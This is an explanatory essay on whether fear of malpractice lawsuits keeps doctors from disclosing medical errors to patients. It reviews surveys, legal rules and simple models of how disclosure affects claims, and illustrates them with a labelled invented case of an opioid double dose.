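# Fear of malpractice suits and clinicians' silence about medical errors

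## What disclosure is and what a clinician risks by it

Disclosure of medical error means telling a patient, or the patient's family, that an error occurred in their care and what effect it had. Medical ethics favours disclosure, but many patients harmed by errors never find out about them. According to *Disclosure of Errors* (2019), a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), doctors have avoided disclosing errors because they fear it will prompt a malpractice lawsuit and because they find the conversation embarrassing and uncomfortable. Lawmakers have mostly tried to address the fear of lawsuits. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael and Van Horn, 2019) counts thirty-nine US states with apology laws, which keep a clinician's apology out of evidence.

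It is hard to establish whether fear of lawsuits keeps doctors silent about their errors. Researchers can count lawsuits and ask doctors what they fear, but they rarely find out what a doctor told a patient.

### Error, injury and negligence

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) defines a medical error as a failure to carry out a planned action as intended, or the use of a wrong plan. An error need not hurt anyone to meet this definition. An adverse event is an injury caused by medical care rather than by the patient's disease. Florida State University College of Medicine's *Patient Safety Definitions* defines negligence as care below the standard that one could reasonably expect of an average physician qualified to treat that patient.

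An invented case shows how an error, an adverse event and negligence differ. A doctor orders 10 mg of an opioid painkiller and a nurse draws up 20 mg. If a colleague notices before the nurse gives the drug, there has been an error and a near miss, but no injury. If the patient gets the full 20 mg and only sleeps through the afternoon, there has been an error but no adverse event. If the patient's breathing slows and they spend the next two days in intensive care, the error has caused an adverse event. Whether anyone was negligent depends on why the nurse drew up the wrong dose. The nurse probably fell below the standard of care if they skipped a double-check that the ward requires, but may not have if they made every check and were misled by a confusing new label.

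Suppose the nurse gives exactly 10 mg, and the patient, who has never had the drug before, reacts badly to it. This is an adverse event without an error. If the chart had recorded an earlier allergic reaction to the drug, the injury would have been preventable and possibly due to negligence.

In real cases, even highly trained reviewers reading the same patient's records agree only moderately on whether an adverse event took place, according to AHRQ's *Adverse Events, Near Misses, and Errors* (2019). The same primer describes a case from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which searched hospital records for injuries due to care. A middle-aged man had rectal bleeding. His physician did a limited examination of the bowel, found nothing, and kept reassuring him as the bleeding continued. Twenty-two months later he had colon cancer that had spread. Reviewers thought a proper work-up might have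 found the cancer while it was curable, and they blamed substandard care. But a patient in that position can easily attribute his condition to the cancer alone, and may never suspect that the examination was inadequate unless somebody tells him.

Authors also define the terms differently, which makes their numbers hard to compare. Andrew (2025), in *A no-fault approach to medical error*, treats "error" and "negligence" as synonyms. *The Relationship Between Barriers to Medical Error Disclosure and Patient Safety Culture* counts only mistakes that harm someone, so it would leave out the patient who slept through the afternoon.

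### Telling, reporting, sympathising and admitting fault

A doctor who tells the patient in intensive care "I'm so sorry you've been through this" is expressing sympathy, and could say the same to the patient with the unforeseeable reaction. "You received twice the dose we ordered, and that is why your breathing slowed" is disclosure. "I skipped the check and I shouldn't have" is an admission of fault. An incident report is an account of the error that the nurse files with the hospital or a safety authority. The patient may never see it, so a hospital could collect thousands of these reports a year without disclosing any errors to its patients.

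In practice clinicians mix these up or stop partway. In *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure*, a study of simulated conversations, a physician told the patient "We're so very sorry" and a nurse offered "our deepest apologies for this error". Only the nurse's apology mentions an error. In *The many faces of error disclosure*, Fein, Hilborne and Spiritus (2007) asked focus groups of administrators, doctors and nurses how they would describe a hypothetical error that had harmed a patient. Their descriptions did not always connect the error clearly with the harm. A patient who hears that the dose was "a little higher than planned", and later that there was "some trouble with your breathing", may still not know what happened, even though both statements are true.

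Hospitals also seem far more willing to explain mistakes than to accept responsibility for them. *Does Sorry Work?* (Ho and Liu, 2011), an economic study of apology laws, cites a survey of hospital risk managers in which 92% said they responded to mistakes with an explanation, 68% would include an apology and 33% would accept responsibility. Some policies use "disclosure" more broadly than most studies do. The New South Wales handbook quoted in *Recognition of medical error* calls for open disclosure whenever a patient has been harmed, whether or not there was an error.

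The legal consequences differ too. Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* that in a US lawsuit the patient's lawyers can demand the medical chart and personal communications, but not the conclusions of a hospital's peer review committee, the group of clinicians that looks into deaths and serious complications. So a doctor can be quite frank with that committee and still have a legal reason to be guarded with the patient. Apology laws give some protection to what the doctor tells the patient. A partial law covers only expressions of sympathy, and a full law also covers admissions of fault.

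### Lawsuits, licences and no-fault schemes

A malpractice claim is a patient's demand for compensation on the ground that negligent care caused injury. The medical reference work StatPearls points out that an error alone is not enough to win one. In a US court, the patient has to prove that the clinician owed a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of care, and that the breach caused the patient damage. The patient has to prove this to a probability of more than 50%.

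A clinician's duty to a hospital patient is seldom in doubt, and courts have found a duty in weaker relationships too. In *Adams v. Via Christi Regional Medical Center*, which Attaluri and colleagues describe, a former patient in early pregnancy had abdominal pain, and her mother phoned the physician, who gave some advice. The patient died of a ruptured ectopic pregnancy, and the court held the physician liable although he had neither spoken to her nor examined her. Patients can usually feel damage, but breach and causation are harder for them to see, and disclosure reveals both. The patient in the dose example knows about the intensive care stay, but only the staff know about the 20 mg.

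Once a patient sues, the doctor's insurer normally hires the defence lawyer. Each side collects documents and questions the other under oath, and most cases settle before trial. Doctors win about eight in ten of the cases that do reach trial, by StatPearls' figure. They also seldom pay the damages themselves, since liability insurance, in the account of the Congressional Research Service's *Medical Malpractice*, insulates them from the direct cost. (Punitive damages are an exception: the law forbids insurers to pay them.)

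The time and distress of a lawsuit, and the mark it can leave on a doctor's record, probably matter more to the doctor than the money. When an insurer pays a patient's written demand on a doctor's behalf, it must report the payment to a federal database, the National Practitioner Data Bank, which hospitals can consult when the doctor applies for a job. According to the Data Bank's training slides, a report shows only that somebody paid, not that malpractice occurred. That may be little comfort to the doctor, particularly as some insurance policies let the insurer settle a defensible case without the doctor's agreement.

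Licensing bodies work separately from the courts. Each US state has a medical board, and the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline* describes how these boards work. Patients, other health professionals, hospitals and government agencies can complain about a physician. The board investigates, holds hearings, and can impose anything from a reprimand or a compulsory course to probation, suspension or loss of the licence. Its grounds include failing to meet the accepted standard of care and keeping inadequate records, neither of which requires an injury. Boards also check malpractice data for problem doctors, and some open an investigation automatically after a certain number of settlements in a certain period, so settlements paid by an insurer can still lead to a physician's suspension.

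No-fault compensation largely removes the risk of a lawsuit but leaves most of the other risks a clinician faces. In New Zealand, as Andrew describes it, patients injured by treatment apply to a public insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation, and do not have to prove negligence. In exchange, they lose the right to sue for compensation. They can still sue for exemplary damages, which punish outrageous conduct, but they rarely do, and they would have to show intent or reckless indifference. They can also complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, an independent ombudsman, and a complaint can lead to a hearing before a disciplinary tribunal that can suspend clinicians or strike them off. In exceptional cases, the police prosecute.

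### The argument from legal fear

The claim that legal fear explains silence is really four claims:

1. Clinicians fear legal penalties for their errors.
2. This fear keeps them from telling patients.
3. Telling a patient does raise the penalty a clinician can expect.
4. If the penalty went away, clinicians would tell patients more often.

People tend to assert together that clinicians fear malpractice suits, that this fear keeps them silent about errors, that the fear is accurate, and that removing its cause would help. The Doctors Company's *Institute of Medicine Report*, a page by a malpractice insurer, quotes with approval the statement that the threat of malpractice "discourages the disclosure of errors". That statement covers only the first two claims.

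A doctor who wrongly believes that honesty invites a lawsuit will keep just as quiet as one who is right, but the mistaken doctor needs better information. A new law will do little for someone who has not heard of it or does not trust it. As for the actual risk, the modelling study *Disclosure of medical injury to patients* (2007) found that forecasts of less litigation after disclosure did not hold up. McMichael and Van Horn point out that patients who learn of an error may have more reason to claim, even if no jury hears the apology.

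Removing the penalty might also fail to make doctors more open, because something else may have been keeping them quiet, such as shame, doubt about whether the error caused the harm, or habits from medical training. The law professors David Hyman and Charles Silver made a version of this argument in 2005. *Fear of Litigation Is Not Why Doctors Fail to...*, a page by the Center for Justice & Democracy, an advocacy group that defends patients' right to sue, quotes two of their points. They wrote that no statistical study had linked exposure to malpractice suits with less reporting of errors. They also wrote that none of the many histories of malpractice litigation describes an earlier time when doctors were candid with patients until lawsuits stopped them.

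The historical point seems stronger. Few people have measured the outcome, so a lack of studies is weak evidence, and reporting an error is not the same as disclosing it to the patient. But if doctors kept quiet before they had much reason to fear lawsuits, then fear of lawsuits cannot fully explain their silence, and abolishing lawsuits might change less than reformers hope.

### When silence pays

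How far would a penalty have to fall before a clinician spoke up? Imagine one who weighs personal penalties and nothing else. That clinician discloses if

(chance of a claim after telling) × (cost of that claim) < (chance of a claim after silence) × (cost of that claim).

"Loss" here means everything the clinician minds about a claim, including the months with lawyers and the entry in the data bank. Silence makes a claim less likely, because the patient may never suspect an error; the Congressional Research Service notes that many valid claims are never filed. But a claim that does follow silence could well bring a larger loss, since questioning under oath may bring out the concealment as well as the error. The figures below are invented, and the losses are in arbitrary units.

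| What the clinician does | Chance of a claim | Loss if a claim comes | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays silent | 2% | 150 | 3 |
| Discloses | 10% | 60 | 6 |
| Discloses, after a reform cuts the loss to 50 | 10% | 50 | 5 |
| Discloses, after a reform cuts the loss to 30 | 10% | 30 | 3 |

Before any reform, the clinician's expected loss is 3 from silence and 6 from disclosure, even though a claim after silence is far more painful. A reform that cuts the loss from a claim after disclosure from 60 to 50 lowers the expected loss from disclosure only to 5, so the clinician still stays silent. The loss has to fall below 30 before disclosure becomes the better choice. A study that found no increase in disclosure after a modest reform would therefore not show that legal fear was unimportant, because the reform may have been too small.

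Changes in the chance of a claim could also lead the clinician to disclose. With the loss after disclosure still at 60, the clinician would disclose if the chance of a claim after telling fell below 5%, or if the chance of a claim after silence rose above 4%. The decision also depends on what the clinician believes these chances are. If the true chance of a claim after telling were 4%, disclosure would have an expected loss of 2.4 and be the safer choice, but a clinician who believed the chance was 10% would still stay silent.

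Ho and Liu work out a fuller version of this calculation for apologies. In their model a doctor decides whether to apologise after a bad outcome, and then the patient decides whether to sue. If the patient sues, the doctor makes a take-it-or-leave-it settlement offer, and if the patient refuses it the case goes to court. The doctor's expected bill is

*p*<sub>L</sub> × [*p*<sub>S</sub> × *S* + (1 − *p*<sub>S</sub>) × (*J* + *c*)],

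where *p*<sub>L</sub> is the chance that the patient sues, *p*<sub>S</sub> the chance that the patient accepts the offer *S*, *J* the judgment to expect in court and *c* the doctor's legal costs. An apology raises *J*, because the patient can use it as evidence. It also makes suing feel worse to the patient, which makes a settlement more likely and may head off the suit altogether. A doctor who cares only about money apologises when the bill goes down on balance. An apology law holds *J* at the level it would have had without the apology, and in the model doctors then apologise more often.

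That result depends on the assumption that the patient knows as much as the doctor. Ho and Liu acknowledge that if patients are unsure whether there was a mistake, laws that get doctors to reveal more could produce more lawsuits. An apology can soothe a patient who already knows about the 20 mg, but telling a patient who doesn't know gives them grounds for a claim that they can take to a lawyer, whatever the court later does with the apology. The data also can't show how doctors respond in practice, because Ho and Liu do not observe apologies and assume that the laws produce more of them.

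Under no-fault compensation, a clinician's expected loss from malpractice suits is zero whether or not they disclose an error, leaving aside New Zealand's rare exemplary damages. The risk of a suit therefore gives them no reason either to stay silent or to speak. They can still face complaints and discipline, and if telling the patient makes a complaint more likely, silence may still be safer for them.

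Few clinicians are this single-minded. AHRQ's *Disclosure of Medical Error* bases the duty to disclose on the patient's autonomy and the doctor's obligation to act for the patient, and holds that both favour telling the patient even when doing so is against the doctor's own interests. In the invented example, a clinician who values honesty at more than 3 units would tell the patient under the old law despite the risk of a lawsuit. A clinician who dreads the conversation more than they value honesty would stay silent even if the loss were cut to 30, or under a no-fault scheme.

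## What physicians say about lawsuits and their own silence

Some researchers have asked doctors why they kept quiet about an error, and many doctors say that they fear lawsuits and that this fear has kept them quiet. Other researchers have measured legal risk and openness separately to check whether doctors who face or expect more lawsuits are less open. These studies mostly find that legal risk makes little difference.

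### The reasons doctors give

In May 2009 Lisa Iezzoni of Massachusetts General Hospital and her colleagues sent a survey about honesty with patients to 3,500 American doctors in seven specialties. They published the results in *Health Affairs* in 2012. About one in five respondents said that fear of a lawsuit had kept them from fully disclosing a mistake to a patient in the previous year.

The researchers got 1,891 replies, which *Study: Some Physicians Not Always Honest With Patients* (KFF Health News) describes as almost two-thirds. But 1,891 is 54% of 3,500, so the researchers presumably dropped some doctors from the count, perhaps because they were ineligible. The survey was anonymous. It excluded osteopaths, doctors still in specialist training and doctors at federally owned hospitals, according to *Not all doctors fully disclose errors, pharma ties, bad prognoses, survey finds* (I.M.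 Matters, 2012).

The one-in-five figure is a share of all the doctors who replied, including any who made no errors that year. The question also combines an act with a motive, so a doctor who hid an error out of shame could truthfully answer no, as could one who told the patient everything. The table uses invented numbers to show three very different situations that could each produce the same 20%, for 1,000 doctors who each made at most one error in the year.

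| Situation | Made an error | Held back for fear of a lawsuit | Held back for another reason | Told the patient fully |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 250 | 200 | 0 | 50 |
| B | 900 | 200 | 500 | 200 |
| C | 900 | 200 | 0 | 700 |

In A and B, about four in five of the doctors who made an error held something back, compared with only about one in five in C. Fear of lawsuits explains all of the silence in A and C but less than a third of it in B. If the doctors answered honestly, the survey puts a rough upper limit of 200 in every 1,000 on how many would have told a patient more that year without that fear.

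The physicians may not have answered honestly. Iezzoni and colleagues thought their figures might be too low, because people tend to give answers that others will approve of. A commentator in Physician's Weekly first reacted to the one-in-five figure by tweeting "And 80% lied." The commentator doubted that so many doctors could have gone a year without making a mistake, or that all those who made one had admitted it.

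Surveys can measure how often doctors disclose errors if they first ask whether the doctor has made one. In *Malpractice Awareness among Surgeons and Surgical Trainees in Ethiopia*, 57 of 204 respondents said they had made a serious error in their surgical practice, and 34 of those 57 had told the patient. That is a disclosure rate of about 60%, but only among people willing to admit to a serious error. The other 147 said they had never made one. Some of them were trainees with short careers, but others may not have wanted to admit an error.

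Brophy (2012), in *Exploring Physicians' Attitudes about and Behavior in Communicating with Patients*, points out that the questions in Iezzoni's survey could detect departures from professional norms but were not meant to explain them. Brophy distinguishes doctors who conceal something for their own sake, for instance because they fear litigation, from those who want to spare the patient distress.

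In the same survey, about 55% of the doctors had described a patient's prognosis as better than the facts warranted, which suggests that sparing patients is common. Fear of a lawsuit is an unlikely reason for this. Iezzoni told O'Reilly (2012), in *Some doctors shield whole truth from patients, survey shows*, that the doctors might have been trying to be kind. Doctors who are used to softening bad news may well soften news of their own errors too, whatever the law says.

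Many of the doctors also had reservations about the duty to disclose errors. O'Reilly reports that 88.7% completely agreed that doctors should fully inform patients of the benefits and risks of treatment, but only 65.9% completely agreed that they should disclose all significant errors to the patients affected. At universities and medical centres, 78.1% completely agreed with disclosing serious errors, compared with 60.5% in practices of one or two doctors. Legal fear could be behind some of these reservations, but doctors who don't accept that patients should always be told might stay silent even if they had no fear of being sued.

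Doctors outside the United States also mention lawsuits. At a single cancer hospital in the Italian region of Basilicata, 15 of the 48 doctors who filled in a questionnaire (31%) gave fear of legal claims as a reason for their reluctance to adopt a policy of full disclosure. D'Errico, Pennelli and colleagues (2015) describe this research in English in *The right to be informed and fear of disclosure*. Turillazzi and Neri (2014), in *Medical error disclosure*, cite it as a "regional" survey in which up to 31% of healthcare providers did not report errors because of liability concerns. That overstates the finding, because being reluctant to adopt a disclosure policy is not the same as having hidden an error.

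D'Errico and colleagues rank fear of losing the patient's trust slightly higher than fear of lawsuits, at 33%, but they give the count as six doctors. Six is 33% of 18, the number who admitted to an error in the previous year. So either the two percentages have different denominators, in which case lawsuits were a much more common worry, or "6" is a misprint for 16. With so few doctors, the survey shows little more than that some at this hospital worried about lawsuits.

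Interviews give a better idea of how the fear works. Sattar, Johnson and Lawton (2020), in *The views and experiences of patients and health-care professionals*, combined fifteen interview and focus-group studies from seven countries, with 829 health professionals among the participants. The professionals described four obstacles to disclosure:

- a culture of blame at work, including fear of discipline or of losing their job
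- the wish to avoid litigation
- never having learned how to hold such a conversation
- inconsistent guidance from managers and senior colleagues

Studies like these can't show how common each obstacle is, but they do show that a clinician may stay silent because of somebody else's legal fear. One nurse told a family about an error, and her manager lectured her that "bedside nurses are not trained to discern litigiousness". Thomas Gallagher, a physician at the University of Washington, heard something similar in focus groups with doctors and patients. In the university's *Doctors should consider providing more information to patients about medical errors* (2003), he describes hospitals telling doctors to disclose the error but to say nothing that would imply blame. A nurse who follows her manager's orders may not fear a lawsuit herself, so a survey about her own fears would miss how the law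 influences what she tells patients.

Fear of lawsuits can also make people disclose errors. In a British study that Sattar and colleagues include, one participant called openness "quite a self-preserving thing to do", because patients who suspect a cover-up go to solicitors. Professionals in that study generally expected patients to be more understanding if staff were honest. Sattar and colleagues suggest that a recent legal duty of candour may have influenced these views.

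### Comparing doctors who face different legal risks

Canadian and American doctors do similar work but face different legal risks. Patients in both countries have to prove fault, but Canadian doctors are sued about a quarter as often as American doctors, according to AHRQ's *Studies reveal that error disclosure is similar among American and Canadian doctors*. Canadian lawyers rarely work for a share of the award, punitive damages are rare, and Canadian doctors pay much lower insurance premiums. American Medical News' *Medical errors* (2006) puts the rate of lawsuits against Canadian doctors at a fifth of the American rate.

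In *US and Canadian physicians' attitudes and experiences regarding disclosing errors to patients* (2006), Gallagher, Waterman and colleagues used this difference to test the effect of legal risk. They surveyed 2,637 physicians by mail in Canada, Washington and Missouri, with a response rate of 62.9%. The American Medical Association classed both US states as in a liability crisis. If fear of lawsuits were the main reason for silence, the Canadians should have been clearly more open.

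American and Canadian surgeons were about equally likely to have disclosed an error to a patient, at 66% and 65%. Physicians' attitudes were also similar in the two countries. Across both, 98% of physicians thought doctors should disclose serious errors and 78% thought they should disclose minor ones, though 74% expected disclosing a serious error to be very difficult. Fifty-eight percent had disclosed a serious error, and 85% of those were satisfied with how it went. Physicians who thought lawsuits were more likely supported disclosure about as much as those who thought them less likely.

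Gallagher told American Medical News that doctors' attitudes may stem much more from the culture of medicine than from the malpractice environment. The survey provides some evidence for that view, but two of the four characteristics it found to be associated with stronger support for disclosing serious errors relate to lawsuits.

| Characteristic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Believes disclosure makes patients less likely to sue | 1.58 |
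| Does not work in private practice | 1.47 |
| Is Canadian | 1.43 |
| Is a surgeon | 1.26 |

An odds ratio of 1.43 is a modest difference. If half of the American doctors strongly supported disclosure, about 59% of otherwise similar Canadians would. We would expect more support among Canadians if fear of lawsuits reduced support for disclosure, but other differences between the two countries might explain the result.

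The survey was not well suited to finding a larger difference, because 98% of doctors agreed with the statement, leaving little disagreement for the law to explain. Some of that agreement was also lukewarm. Fierce Healthcare's *Doctors, risk managers view apologies, error disclosure, differently* describes another survey in which only 49% of physicians strongly agreed that serious errors should be disclosed, compared with 70% of hospital risk managers. Whether a doctor has ever disclosed an error is also a crude measure of conduct, because a surgeon who has told one patient and hidden five other errors gives the same answer as one who has told all six patients.

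Lauris Kaldjian of the University of Iowa and his colleagues studied doctors' experience of litigation instead of their expectations. In their 2007 survey, 538 faculty physicians, doctors in training and medical students replied, 77% of those approached. Respondents read about a doctor who overlooks a drug allergy in a patient's record and prescribes that drug. Among the faculty and trainee doctors, 97% said they would tell the patient if the drug caused an itchy rash, and 93% if it caused anaphylactic shock and a heart attack.

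*Hypothetical errors easier to 'confess' than real ones* (2007) reports that about 41% of the same doctors had told a patient about an error of their own that caused discomfort or prolonged treatment, and 19% had made such an error without telling the patient. For errors that caused disability or death, 5% had told the patient or family, and 4% had made such an error without telling them. One doctor could belong to both groups, but doctors seem to have hidden serious errors nearly as often as they disclosed them, although 93% had said they would disclose a hypothetical one.

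Doctors who had been through malpractice litigation were no less inclined to disclose errors. This is evidence against the idea that being sued makes doctors less willing to disclose. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fear, because a doctor who has been through a lawsuit may dread the next one less than a colleague who has only heard about them. Older doctors have also had more years in which a patient might sue them, and Kaldjian's survey found that more experienced doctors were more willing to disclose. Experience could therefore mask some deterrent effect of lawsuits.

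A survey of hospitals suggests the opposite. In *Hospital disclosure practices*, Lamb, Studdert and Bohmer (2003) asked risk managers at a nationally representative sample of US hospitals what their hospital would do in particular cases. The risk managers were much less likely to disclose preventable harm than equally severe unpreventable harm. Hospitals with major concerns about the malpractice implications of disclosure were twice as likely to be reluctant to disclose preventable harm. Overall, the hospitals seemed to disclose very little. Half of them reported fewer than 5 disclosures per 10,000 admissions, while general estimates suggest there were 290 to 370 harms they could have disclosed.

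One likely reason legal worries matter in this survey and not in the others is that Lamb and colleagues asked about the legal consequences of disclosure. Silence protects a doctor only if telling the patient would increase the legal risk. Kaldjian instead asked whether doctors had been through litigation, and Gallagher and colleagues related doctors' support for disclosure to how likely they thought lawsuits were.

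In the survey by Gallagher and colleagues, 66% of doctors agreed that disclosing a serious error reduces malpractice risk. At the Italian cancer hospital, 23 of the 48 doctors thought so, only 6 disagreed, and the rest left the question blank. For doctors who believe this, rightly or not, fear of a lawsuit is a reason to tell the patient. If fear pushes some doctors towards telling patients and others towards silence, a survey of both could find no overall link between fear and openness, even if fear influenced nearly all of them.

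This would also explain why the belief that disclosure makes patients less likely to sue had the highest of the four odds ratios. It is consistent with Iezzoni's result too, because a third of doctors did not agree that disclosure reduces the risk, which is more than enough to include the one in five who held something back. But doctors may form the belief after choosing whether to disclose, since those who have decided to be honest will want to think that honesty is safe, and those who have hidden an error will want to think that telling the patient would have been dangerous.

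### What doctors choose to say

A doctor can support disclosure, talk to the patient and still not mention the error. Gallagher, Garbutt and colleagues (2006), in *Choosing your words carefully*, tested for this with the same 2,637 physicians. Each physician read one of four descriptions of a serious error, two for medical specialists and two for surgeons. In each pair, one error would be fairly obvious to a patient who was told nothing, and the other less obvious. The physicians then chose from scripted statements what they would tell the patient.

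Although 98% of physicians in the survey had endorsed disclosing serious errors, only 42% chose to say explicitly that an error had occurred. Another 56% chose statements that mentioned the adverse event but not the error, which in the painkiller example would mean mentioning the slowed breathing but not the 20 mg. About 19% would not volunteer anything about the cause, and 63% would not say specifically how they would prevent such errors.

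According to HospiMedica's *Some Doctors Hesitant to Disclose Medical Errors* (2006), physicians' attitudes about the relationship between disclosure and malpractice predicted how much they would tell a patient about an error in a hypothetical case. Canadian physicians disclosed more than Americans in these cases, but they were no more likely to report having disclosed a serious error in real life. Perhaps the threat of a lawsuit affects how doctors describe an error more than whether they talk to the patient at all. This evidence is only suggestive, since it compares scripted answers about imaginary patients with doctors' memories of real ones.

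The physicians were also more candid when the patient was likely to notice the error. Of those who read about a more obvious error, 51% would mention it explicitly, compared with 32% of those who read about a less obvious one. A doctor calculating the legal risk would behave this way, because silence offers less protection if the patient can work out what happened. But so would a doctor who is embarrassed, or who thinks a patient who has noticed something is owed an explanation.

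Surgeons were somewhat more likely than other physicians to strongly support disclosing serious errors, and in Iezzoni's survey general surgeons were among the specialists most likely to support it completely. But only 19% of surgical specialists would explicitly mention the error in their scenario, compared with 58% of medical specialists. The two groups were given different scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, it would be unwise to predict what a surgeon will tell a patient from what the surgeon thinks doctors in general should do.

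An experiment by Garavalia, at the University of Minnesota, suggests that doctors are more comfortable telling patients that something went wrong than that someone was at fault. In 2017 and 2018 Garavalia randomly assigned physicians to answer questions about disclosing either medical errors or adverse events. The average rating for how likely they were to tell patients was 7.47 for errors and 9.04 for adverse events. Only 18% of those approached replied, 292 in all, so the averages may not hold for physicians generally. But the random assignment makes it likely that the difference came from the questions and not from the kind of doctor who answered them. Doctors' reluctance to mention fault is consistent with what a defence lawyer would advise, but shame could also explain it.

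### How much weight the answers can bear

Doctors who blame lawsuits for their silence may be mistaken about their motives, or may prefer a respectable excuse. It is easier to tell a researcher "I was afraid of being sued" than "I couldn't face her husband." A doctor might have both reasons, and would then have stayed silent even without the legal risk. Surveys that ask doctors for their reasons would therefore overstate how much legal fear matters.

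Other biases work in the opposite direction. Some doctors are too ashamed to admit, even anonymously, that they hid an error to protect themselves, and the most fearful may not answer at all. In *The intention to disclose medical errors among doctors in a referral hospital*, a study from Malaysia, many doctors refused to take part despite assurances of anonymity. The study attributes this mostly to fear of litigation, since the doctors thought its purpose was to expose their shortcomings.

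The comparison with Canada has a different weakness, which is that Canadian doctors could still be sued. They worried about this much less than American doctors did, so the survey did compare groups with different levels of fear, but even a quarter of the American risk may be enough to keep a doctor quiet. New Zealand is a better test because patients there can hardly sue at all.

I am fairly confident that many doctors fear lawsuits and that some have told patients less than they should because of it. It is much less clear how many patients would have learned of an error if their doctor had not been afraid. I read the surveys as suggesting that the fear mainly affects doctors who think disclosure invites a claim, and that it affects what they leave out more than whether they speak.

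### More recent surveys

Two recent surveys suggest that the fear persists, but they cannot show a trend because neither repeats the American questions. *Breaking the Silence* (Elseesy, Almezraq and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 255 nurses at a hospital in Hofuf, Saudi Arabia, in the summer of 2024. Only 18% reported disclosing errors to patients or their families, while 34.5% had disclosed them to other health professionals. The other 82% may include nurses who had no error to disclose.

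Elseesy and colleagues asked the nurses to rate possible barriers from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Fear of losing the patient's trust averaged 3.64, uncertainty about how much to tell the patient 3.31, fear of litigation 3.28 and fear of shame 3.24. These averages are close together and not far above the midpoint of 3, so lawsuits look like one worry among several. The study used a convenience sample, and head nurses sent out the questionnaire over WhatsApp, which may have made some nurses cautious about what they admitted.

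The other survey, *How does patient-centered hospital culture affect clinical physicians' medical professional attitudes*, asked roughly 230 doctors in Chinese public hospitals whether physicians should tell patients or families about significant errors. Of these doctors, 51.5% completely agreed and 42.4% somewhat agreed. Full agreement was lower than the 65.9% in Iezzoni's American survey, though differences in wording and culture make the two hard to compare. The Chinese survey does not show whether legal fear lay behind the doctors' reservations.

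### Other explanations for silence

Researchers have suggested many other reasons for doctors' silence. In *Physicians still resist full disclosure of errors*, Kaldjian, who reviewed more than 300 papers on disclosure, says he thinks a doctor is likely to be more concerned about having failed the patient than about a lawsuit. He also mentions anxiety, damage to a doctor's reputation and medicine's competitive culture. Sometimes only one person knows about the error, so nobody else will raise it. Doctors may want to spare the patient worry, or may not know what to say. Some also have reason to fear reprisals other than lawsuits. About three in five of the Ethiopian surgeons and trainees had been physically or verbally assaulted by patients or the people with them.

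Kelly and Quick's 2019 study of the history of candour in medicine also supports Hyman and Silver's historical point. *Promoting quality improvement* reports their finding that reluctance to tell patients about harm emerged long before modern liability systems. Over the period they studied, doctors came to favour discussing mistakes openly among themselves so that they could learn from them, but the profession never agreed that patients should be told too.

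## Whether telling the patient makes a lawsuit more likely

Doctors disagree about whether telling a patient about an error is legally risky. Disclosure alerts some patients to a claim they would never have known they had, but it also removes some of the anger and suspicion that lead patients to sue.

If the staff immediately tell the patient about the 20 mg double dose of painkiller, the patient might call a lawyer, or might forgive an error they would have sued over if another doctor had found it in the chart a year later. Whether disclosure leads to more lawsuits overall depends on how many patients react in each way.

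### Patients who never knew they had a claim

David Studdert, Michelle Mello and colleagues tried to predict the overall effect in *Disclosure of medical injury to patients*. They had to use a model because there was almost no direct evidence, as Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation*, point out. The model starts with all the patients whom medical care has injured. A few of them claim compensation already, and most never do. Now suppose that hospitals tell all of them about their injuries. Some of those who would have claimed no longer want to, and some of those who would not have claimed now do. In symbols, the number of claims changes by

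*N* × [(1 − *c*) × *p* − *c* × *d*],

where *N* is the number of injured patients, *c* the share who claim without disclosure, *p* the share of the others whom disclosure prompts to claim, and *d* the share of existing claimants whom it deters.

The result depends heavily on *c*. The table uses invented numbers for 10,000 injured patients, of whom 3% would claim without disclosure.

| Existing claimants deterred | Other patients prompted | Claims before | Claims after |
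|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% | 300 | 247 |
| 50% | 2% | 300 | 344 |
| 50% | 5% | 300 | 635 |
| 100% | 5% | 300 | 485 |

With only 300 claimants among 10,000 injured patients, claims would rise by more than half if disclosure deterred all 300 but prompted one in twenty of the other 9,700 to claim. If 30% of injured patients already claimed, deterring half of them would reduce the total unless disclosure prompted more than 21% of the rest to claim.

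Studdert and colleagues, who rejected forecasts of fewer or cheaper claims, thought the more pressing question was how large the increase would be.

The model's weak point is that nobody had measured *p* and *d*. In the example, if disclosure deters half of the existing claimants, claims fall when it prompts 1% of the other patients to make a claim and rise when it prompts 2%. It would be very hard to guess that share so precisely. The model does show that disclosure could deter most of the patients who would have sued and still lead to more claims. A hospital could easily miss this if it hears only from angry patients and not from the larger group who don't suspect an error.

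A hospital's costs may rise more slowly than the number of claims if patients who hear the truth early settle sooner and for less. Disclosure may also prevent some claims that would have failed anyway. For example, a patient who had an unforeseeable allergic reaction may decide not to sue after learning that nobody made a mistake.

### What patients say they would do

In *How does routine disclosure of medical error affect patients' propensity to sue*, Helmchen, Richards and McDonald (2010) report a 2008 survey of a representative sample of 1,018 Illinois adults. They asked respondents what they knew about medical errors, and whether they would sue or recommend a provider that disclosed an error and offered to put it right. McKnight's, a trade publication for nursing homes, reported that respondents were twice as likely to recommend a provider that told them about the error. It also cited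 an earlier interview in which Helmchen said the survey gave no sign that disclosure would make patients more likely to sue.

American Medical News (2010) reports that only 10% of respondents thought their own physician would be "very likely" to disclose an error. Among those who had experienced a medical error, 44% said they would be very likely to sue despite the disclosure, and they were more willing to sue than other respondents. Their answers may be the best guide to what real patients would do, because they have been in that position. But if few doctors disclose errors, many of these respondents were probably remembering a badly handled error.

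A survey of patients in California gives more support to the idea that honesty prevents lawsuits. According to Relias Media's *Admit small errors, pay for larger ones*, the researchers asked patients how they would want their doctor to respond to a minor, a moderate and a severe mistake. Nearly all (98%) wanted some acknowledgement of even a minor mistake. After a moderate mistake, 12% said they would be likely to sue if the doctor told them about it, compared with 20% if the doctor did not.

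This comparison assumes that every patient knows about the mistake. The 20% are questionnaire respondents imagining that they know about an error and that their doctor hid it, but a real patient whose doctor says nothing may never find out. If patients did exactly what they told the researchers, and only half of those who weren't told discovered the error, about 10% would sue after silence, compared with 12% after disclosure. Disclosure would lead to fewer lawsuits only if more than 60% of the patients who weren't told found out some other way.

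A study that describes an error to its respondents can show whether candour makes people less angry, but it can't show how many new claims come from patients who had suspected nothing.

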